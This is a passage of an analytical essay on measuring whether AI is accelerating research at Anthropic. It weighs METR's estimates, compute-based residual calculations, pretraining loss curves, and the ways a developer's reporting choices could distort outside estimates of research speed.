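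Anthropic also shared staff surveys, measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of AI speedup, and its forecasts for a future model. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. For the unreleased models, METR presumably had to rely on scores that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

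Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable answers. Lorica cautions that the result may not carry over to messier work.

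The main public evidence is AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new slope, about 29 points a year, is almost exactly the one Anthropic had reported in April with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. The estimate had therefore stayed nearly the same for half a year as new models came out, which is better support for it than Mythos Preview alone could provide.

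The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis, METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there is hardly an acceleration to explain. Including models from every developer brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons:

- Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Part of the later rise would then be the scores catching up with what the models could already do, and 1.4 would be nearer the truth.
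- Other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then be too high for their real ability, and the figure for Anthropic alone would be the better guide.

Including the unreleased models in METR's chart raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

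dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a mixed account fits the data quite well. In this version there is a substantial jump at Mythos Preview, and progress is then 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points differently. They may be different versions of the same pretrained models, in which case METR had fewer independent data points than the chart suggests.

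Under the baseline, a slope ratio of 1.63 still means a residual 2.1 times as large as before. Which of the two accounts is right matters more for forecasts, because a developer can't repeat a jump from one very large model every few months but may be able to keep up a faster pace of research.

### How far the residual goes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Checking this is the subtraction step of the residual test, which METR could do with real figures. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, but public information supports the conclusion. Even at a slope ratio of 1.5, the bottom of METR's interval, training compute would have to grow about 20-fold a year to explain the acceleration without faster software progress.

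Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, a full year would cost about $40 billion, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. These totals include compute for customers and experiments. If total spending grew fourfold in a year while training compute grew 20-fold, the share spent on training would have to grow fivefold at constant prices. At a slope ratio of 1.9, that share would have to grow about 17-fold. Such a shift is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

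So the residual very probably rose. Under the baseline, METR's interval implies that it grew to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its earlier size, with a central value of 2.6. The main reason for doubt is METR's lowest alternative estimate, a slope ratio of 1.1, which a small increase in compute growth would be enough to explain.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. The residual doesn't support either statement, because it includes every improvement other than training compute. METR must have relied on its interviews and on internal data about how research was going, but readers can't examine the argument because, Cotra reports, Anthropic had the reasons for the attribution redacted.

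Readers can still ask whether the guess implies a believable labour speedup. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Training compute also contributes to progress, so software would have to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
2. If labour and research compute matter equally, the labour speedup has to be the square of that number, or 4 to 9.
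3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might have to be about 10.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are very rough and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

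Other estimates are much lower. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred a labour speedup of about 2.5 from the amount of code Anthropic merged in the second quarter. When Mythos Preview came out, Redwood Research considered even a speedup of 4 very unlikely. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, expected overall progress in 2026 to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Newer models may have helped researchers far more by October than in the spring. Otherwise, something besides faster researchers must have contributed.

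### Anthropic's August statement

Anthropic put the speedup below a factor of two in its August risk report, three months before METR published its assessment. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic was comparing its pace with what the pace of the same work would be without AI.

METR's finding does not necessarily conflict with this, because METR compared progress now with progress before October 2025. Its figures can be converted into a comparison of current progress with and without AI. If progress is now 1.9 times its old rate and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate. AI would then make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18).

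By that measure Anthropic was right, by some margin. But the report's claim was about research, which produces only the software part of progress. Under the baseline, effective compute now grows by 2.62 OOM a year, of which 2.02 comes from software. Without AI, software would contribute 1.03 OOM, so AI makes software progress about 2.0 times as fast. The same evidence can therefore support "well below two" or "about two", depending on how a reader interprets "research".

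In its review of the August report, part of the same project, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the private version of the report that the speedup might exceed a factor of two. Anthropic's own evidence therefore did not justify a firm "not yet".

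The August report was more relevant than the one before it because it reported directly on how AI was speeding up research. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before it could do the research by itself. METR accepted the conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 only because of evidence that had appeared since that report, including METR's own tests of the model.

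Cotra goes further than METR did about July, concluding from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The policy requires a doubling, and METR's central estimate is close enough to two that whether Anthropic has met this condition is a matter of judgement. The policy's other condition, that AI is a plausible cause, is easier to meet, but it is the one critics have challenged.

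### Did research compute do part of the work?

On 28 November, Tadepalli argued that METR had credited AI with too much. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but experiments also need compute, and Anthropic had every reason to give faster researchers more of it. By Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute:

value of one more unit of research compute ∝ (labour / research compute)^0.55

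Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each extra unit of research compute is then worth K^0.55 times as much as before, because there are more ideas to test with it. Tadepalli assumes that compute has a constant marginal cost, meaning that the next chip-hour costs the same however many the company already uses. It then pays to add compute until the ratio of labour to compute is back where it was, so research compute also rises K-fold. Software progress rises by:

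K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and research compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result of applying these shares to METR's 80%: AI's share of the acceleration falls to 44%, research compute accounts for 36%, and the other 20% remains unexplained.

Tadepalli concedes that the marginal cost is probably not constant. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and each further step is likely to cost more than the last. If every doubling of research compute multiplies the marginal cost by m, research compute rises by K^θ instead of K, where:

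θ = 0.55 / (0.55 + log₂ m)

| Marginal cost multiplied by, per doubling | Research compute if K = 4 | Labour's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 4 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 1.35 times | 85% | 68% |

The 44% is therefore sensitive to the cost assumption, and a moderate rise in cost brings AI's share back above half. Barlark reports that labour's share of the joint effect reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with every doubling, which matches the table. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, labour's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

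Tadepalli also answers the objection that Anthropic may not have been able to move compute to its researchers quickly enough. For labour to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if AI developers were not constantly reviewing how they allocate compute.

Another objection is that labour may matter more than the formula assumes, but developers' spending suggests otherwise. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent, and Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute. That points to a labour exponent below 0.5, which would reduce AI's share to under 40%. With an exponent of 0.9, the share would be 72%.

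Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said they could "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said the bottleneck was now ideas and compute rather than code. METR, however, reported seeing no significant bottleneck in experiment compute for the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can increase its research compute when it needs to, which the argument assumes.

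The argument also makes the labour estimates easier to reconcile with the acceleration. If research compute had stayed on its earlier trend, researchers would have had to become about 5.6 times as fast to make the residual 2.6 times as large. If research compute rose in step with labour, a speedup of 2.6 would be enough, which is close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5. This favours Tadepalli's argument, although other combinations of labour and compute would also fit.

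Anthropic has not published its research compute, so Tadepalli has to infer it from what a sensible company would do. You's spending figures don't separate research from serving customers. The argument requires research compute to have grown faster than its earlier trend, but a company whose total spending was already growing fourfold a year could raise its research budget substantially while staying on trend.

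Even if Tadepalli is right about the compute, 44% and 80% may measure different things. In this account, Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Without AI, it would have had little reason to buy it, and the whole 80% would have disappeared. AI's share is 44% only if research compute is assumed to have stayed on its old trend. That assumption is the right one for Tadepalli's policy conclusion that regulators could slow the acceleration by restricting research compute, but it is less relevant to whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

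### Or did reasoning models arrive late?

nostalgebraist offers an explanation that leaves little for AI to have done. Anthropic's bend in late 2025 looks much like the one that reasoning models probably caused at OpenAI in 2024. In both cases the slope suddenly doubled, and the line was roughly straight before and after.

nostalgebraist argues that if coding agents had sped up research on top of the gains from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has sped up once, by about a factor of two. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

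The size of the bend fits the theory, since Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, and METR's slope ratio of 1.9 is just below that range. The theory would also explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If those developers had already sped up by October 2025, adding their models would make the earlier trend steeper and the bend smaller. METR partly concedes the same idea in its view that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

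Anthropic's earlier pace is harder to explain. Before the bend, its models gained about 15.5 points a year on AECI. The best public models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index after reasoning models appeared, and about 7 before. The two indexes agree closely for that period. A company that had yet to benefit from reasoning models should have improved at roughly half of OpenAI's pace, but Anthropic improved faster than that. Both slopes come from few models, but the gap between 15.5 and 7 is large.

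The dates also fit poorly with nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the bend. The explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic did not use reinforcement learning on a large enough scale until later that year. METR saw data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning that might show whether this is true, but the data isn't public.

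METR's account attributes most of the acceleration to other factors in late 2025 and most of it to AI a year later. If a better training method had caused the bend and kept working, as reasoning seems to have done at OpenAI, AI's growing contribution should have made the line steeper still. But the slope was 28.8 points a year in April and about 29 in the autumn, so for METR to be right, the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This could have happened, and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough that a moderate steepening could easily go unnoticed. The public data do not favour METR's account over a single change of method as the explanation.

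OpenAI could provide a better test. Its engineers also work with capable coding agents, so if agents are driving the acceleration, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time. Since February 2026, its models have improved faster at predicting the company's own code, which may be an early sign of this, although it concerns only the first stage of training.

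## Internal measurements and selective reporting

OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict code is a form of pretraining loss. Developers routinely track pretraining loss, and it could replace the capability index in a residual test of the first stage of training. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

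Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated. The model reads text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training better predictors of text, and that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. According to 机器之心's summary of the argument, loss covers many abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and is measurable before reinforcement learning begins.

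### From loss to software efficiency

When methods stay the same, loss falls as a power law in training compute, which is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks this among the most important empirical findings in deep learning. With effective compute in place of training compute, the law becomes:

loss = k × (effective compute)^(−α)

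growth in effective compute (OOM) = log₁₀(last year's loss / this year's loss) / α

Subtracting the growth in training compute leaves the residual. The exponent α has the same role as b, the number of index points per OOM, but a developer can measure α directly by training models of several sizes with methods from a single year.

Suppose the scaling exponent α is 0.05, the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, and the loss of a developer's best model falls from 2.00 to 1.70 in a year. Effective compute has grown by log₁₀(2.00 / 1.70) / 0.05, or 1.41 orders of magnitude (OOM). If training compute grew fourfold, the residual is 0.81 OOM, so software efficiency rose about 6.5-fold. With an α of 0.04, the rise would be about 15-fold, so the exponent needs to be accurate.

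Text is partly unpredictable, so loss also has a floor above zero. Suppose the floor in this example is 1.00, so that the part of the loss that training can remove has fallen from 1.00 to 0.70. An exponent of 0.10 for that part gives the same slope at the starting point, but effective compute now grows by 1.55 OOM and software efficiency about ninefold. The next fall of 0.30 would take another 2.4 OOM. A straight line on a chart of loss could therefore hide accelerating software progress. Nobody knows where the floor is, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty.

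### Two loss curves without compute figures

OpenAI published its curve on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own on 4 December. Each company tests its models on its own text and reports the results in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The table lists some of the values that 机器之心 reports, along with Anthropic's AECI scores for the same models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
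|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's curve runs from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, the typical probability the model gave the right token rose from about 40% to 47%. The sevenfold steepening that Cotra and Denain measured excludes the unreleased model, whose loss is even lower,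 at 0.732.

Part of the bend may be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can't explain a bend in 2026 because OpenAI made the change in 2024, when it introduced GPT-4o, though it could distort the early part of the curve. A larger share of code in the training data might explain some of the bend, because the test text is code.

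OpenAI's chart includes no training compute, so the curve alone doesn't give a residual. With an α of 0.05, the slow early decline amounts to about 0.2 OOM of effective compute a year, which is less than the 0.6 OOM that fourfold growth in training compute would produce without better methods. So either OpenAI was not increasing pretraining compute that fast, or α is much smaller for this text. With the same α, the decline since February 2026 amounts to about 1.7 OOM a year. The residual is 1.1 OOM a year if training compute has grown fourfold a year since then, and 0.2 OOM if it has grown thirtyfold a year.

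Thirtyfold growth would normally be implausible, but OpenAI may have had unapplied research and unused computing power. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim this is certain but considers it the null hypothesis. Loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 0.156 a year since the bend. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle how much of the fall came from larger runs.

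Anthropic's curve starts at a loss of 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023. Loss fell by about 7% a year until Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by about 16% a year up to the internal model from November. Anthropic didn't give the training compute of individual models either, only a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of those released in 2026.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan published the loss curve but argued against using loss as the limit on AI development, chiefly because loss does not capture reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. At 11.2 points per order of magnitude (OOM), a residual based on loss would miss about 2 OOM of effective compute. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on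 model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Publishing both loss and AECI scores would also help the residual test, because together they show which stage of training produced a gain. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 have the same loss, but Fable 5 scored about nine AECI points higher two months later, so almost all of that gain must have come from training after pretraining or from how the model works through a task. The November internal model scored another 16.4 points higher than Fable 5, and its loss was 10% lower, so better pretraining probably contributed.

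The same comparison weakens nostalgebraist's theory that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models about a year later than OpenAI. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 AECI points with no change in pretraining loss. That is nearly 16 points a year, which matches the company's overall pace before the bend. Anthropic was therefore already making large gains from training after pretraining well before October 2025. The theory could still be right if most of those gains came from methods other than large-scale reinforcement learning.

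OpenAI's loss has clearly been improving faster in 2026, but the public capability scores still show no clear acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR proposed on 5 December. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

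Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make loss look worse than it should. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. These changes don't have to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. To make a capability index look worse, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores.

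Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be highly capable but would have an infinite loss. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler changes, such as starting to train models to predict several tokens at once, are harder to judge. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had obscured. These tricks all make software progress look slower, whereas adding training data that resembles the test text makes it look faster.

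Kaplan's remaining objection is about safety rather than measurement. A limit on loss could push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks would be more dangerous.

### Retraining with last year's methods

Patel and Han trained models with old and new recipes using equal compute, and compared them on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models with different training data. A developer could run the same kind of experiment privately and at a much larger scale, without having to guess either model's compute. It would train one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using the same compute, and then work out how much more compute the old methods would need to match the new model's performance.

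The size of the saving depends on the scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) compares two ways of calculating it, using an invented example in which a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

| | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute that 2025 methods would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 scale | 3×10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3-fold |
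| At the 2025 scale | 10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁵ | 2.5-fold |

The first row is the ordinary residual, 0.52 OOM. The second row, 0.40 OOM, leaves out the 0.12 OOM that came from running the new methods with more compute. The researchers would not have gained that 0.12 OOM if the company's training compute had stayed the same. The second row is better for testing research speed because faster compute growth can't inflate it.

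The gap also depends on how often the company measures. Davidson imagines that mixture-of-experts designs cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the saving rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, measuring after compute has tripled overstates the original gain by about 13%, and measuring after it has grown a thousandfold overstates the gain by a factor of more than two. A company that compares its methods every few months largely avoids the problem, because the design is soon part of both the old and the new methods and its growing advantage cancels out. Davidson guesses that companies measure this often, and so thinks the bias in their internal figures is small.

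Davidson wants AI companies to publish data that would show whether this is right. The calculation requires the scaling curve of the old methods, the score of the new methods at the old scale, and the compute used for each. A company that repeated it every quarter would have a direct measure of research speed. Sixfold annual growth in software efficiency cuts the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 1.57 each quarter. If research became twice as fast, that factor would rise to 2.45.

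The company could also test new methods on old data, and old methods on new data. Patel and Han found that the separate effects of data and methods, added together, explained 88% of the variation in their models' scores, so their contributions can be roughly separated, at least in small models. The company could then hold its purchased data fixed to show how much its researchers had contributed apart from that data.

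Small retraining runs would miss some important work. Patel and Han think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Researchers would get no credit for that in a comparison at a hundredth of the frontier's compute. The comparison would also need to include reinforcement learning, or it would have the same main weakness as loss as a measure.

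### How the developer divides its compute

Retraining shows how fast methods improve but not how much compute went into finding them. Tadepalli could only infer that amount for Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee the AI's actions. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three measures from inside the company.

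For the residual test, an outsider needs to know how the allocation of compute changes. Suppose a developer's total compute grows fourfold in a year while the share it uses for research rises from 30% to 60%. Research compute then grows eightfold, to twice what it would be with a constant share. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. The residual rises from 0.78 to 1.07 OOM even if AI has not made any researcher faster. With one snapshot, an outsider can't tell this developer from one that has always used 60% for research, so Anthropic would need to publish the same figures again, with the same definitions.

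A rough outside estimate by You has total compute spending growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Because computing power tends to get cheaper, the amount of compute probably grows faster than the spending. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, so a later fall in the research share could reflect policy rather than a change in how useful experiments are. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company.

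### How reporting choices move the residual

A developer can distort the test using only accurate numbers, by choosing which models, dates and kinds of compute to include. The table below applies five distortions to one year of the illustrative baseline. In the last row, the index's growth had already increased from 15.5 to 29 points a year, roughly as AECI's did.

| Distortion | True residual (OOM a year) | Measured residual |
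|---|---|---|
| Reporting fourfold growth in training compute as twofold | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| Reporting fourfold growth in training compute as eightfold | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Leaving out a new internal model 6.9 points above the best released one | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Training towards the benchmarks in the index, worth 3 points | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Placing the break a year before the acceleration began | 1.99 | 1.38 |

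#### Training compute

Reporting fourfold growth in training compute as twofold adds 0.30 OOM to the residual, or 39% of its baseline value. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour speedup of 1.8 would add the same amount. A developer could report the lower figure by leaving out reinforcement learning while its share of training was growing, and could defend the omission as a matter of how it defines training compute.

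Figures for total compute and its allocation would reveal the error. If total compute grew fourfold and training compute only doubled, training's share must have halved. If the developer's allocation figures show a steady share instead, it has reported too little growth in training compute. Reported eightfold growth would require the share to double, so a steady share would mean the developer reported too much.

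#### Unreleased models

The 6.9 points in the table are the actual gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026. Such a gap affects measured growth only if it changes. If the best internal model was also 6.9 points ahead a year earlier, leaving out both internal models does not change the growth measured over that year. But companies may withhold their best models for longer as the models become more dangerous or as developers agree to delay releases. Public scores would then show a slowdown that had not happened inside the companies.

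A loss curve that includes internal models would reveal the omission. Loss fell by about 5% from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released, and by 10% from Mythos Preview to the November internal model. Evaluators who work inside the company could also test every model that its staff use.

A developer that wants to show an acceleration can do the reverse and add internal models only at the end of the series. This can add up to 6.9 points to the last year's growth, part of which belongs to previous years. The unreleased models in METR's chart raised the slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and add 0.28 OOM a year under the baseline. Scores for the best internal model at each earlier date would show how much of that increase is real.

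#### Benchmark targeting

Developers know which tests the public index includes, and good scores attract customers, so some developers buy or write training tasks that closely resemble those tests. The 3 points in the table roughly equal the advantage that Ho and colleagues found on benchmarks for which companies publish results, although they couldn't rule out chance. If a developer gained the whole advantage within one year, the effect on the residual would look like a labour speedup of 1.7. If the advantage had been the same for years, it would cancel out.

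Loss is of limited use for detecting benchmark targeting, because a rise in the index without a fall in loss could equally come from the kind of reinforcement learning that made o3 much better than GPT-4o. To distinguish the two, an outside group could write new questions after the developer has finished training, keep them private, and use older models to place them on the same scale as the index. If the newest models consistently do worse on the private questions than their index scores predict, and older models do not, the developer has probably been training towards the index.

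#### The breakpoint

The choice of break date can raise or lower the measured speedup. A break placed a year too early mixes a year of slow growth into the later period, so the index appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.44 instead of 1.87. A break placed just before an unusually strong model makes the speedup look larger. Anthropic tried two breakpoints, one model apart. Under the baseline, they imply residuals 2.5 times and 6.8 times as large as before the break.

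A badly chosen break usually shows up within the next few models, because a slope that depends on one strong model will not last. An analyst who doesn't want to wait can test each candidate trend's predictions, as Epoch AI did in April 2026. It also helps to search a second series for a break separately. The retraining results would be the best choice, because they measure software progress without most of the noise in benchmark scores. If their quarterly savings began to grow at about the same date, the bend in the index would be much less likely to be due to chance.

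#### Several distortions at once

Suppose the developer reports fourfold compute growth as twofold and also gains 3 points from benchmark targeting. The measured residual is then 1.35 OOM. Without these distortions, a residual that large would require a labour speedup of 2.7. If the developer also leaves out its best internal model, the residual falls to 0.73 OOM, almost exactly the true value. An outsider would conclude that the developer's research was progressing at the usual rate and would have no reason to suspect that any of the three inputs was wrong.
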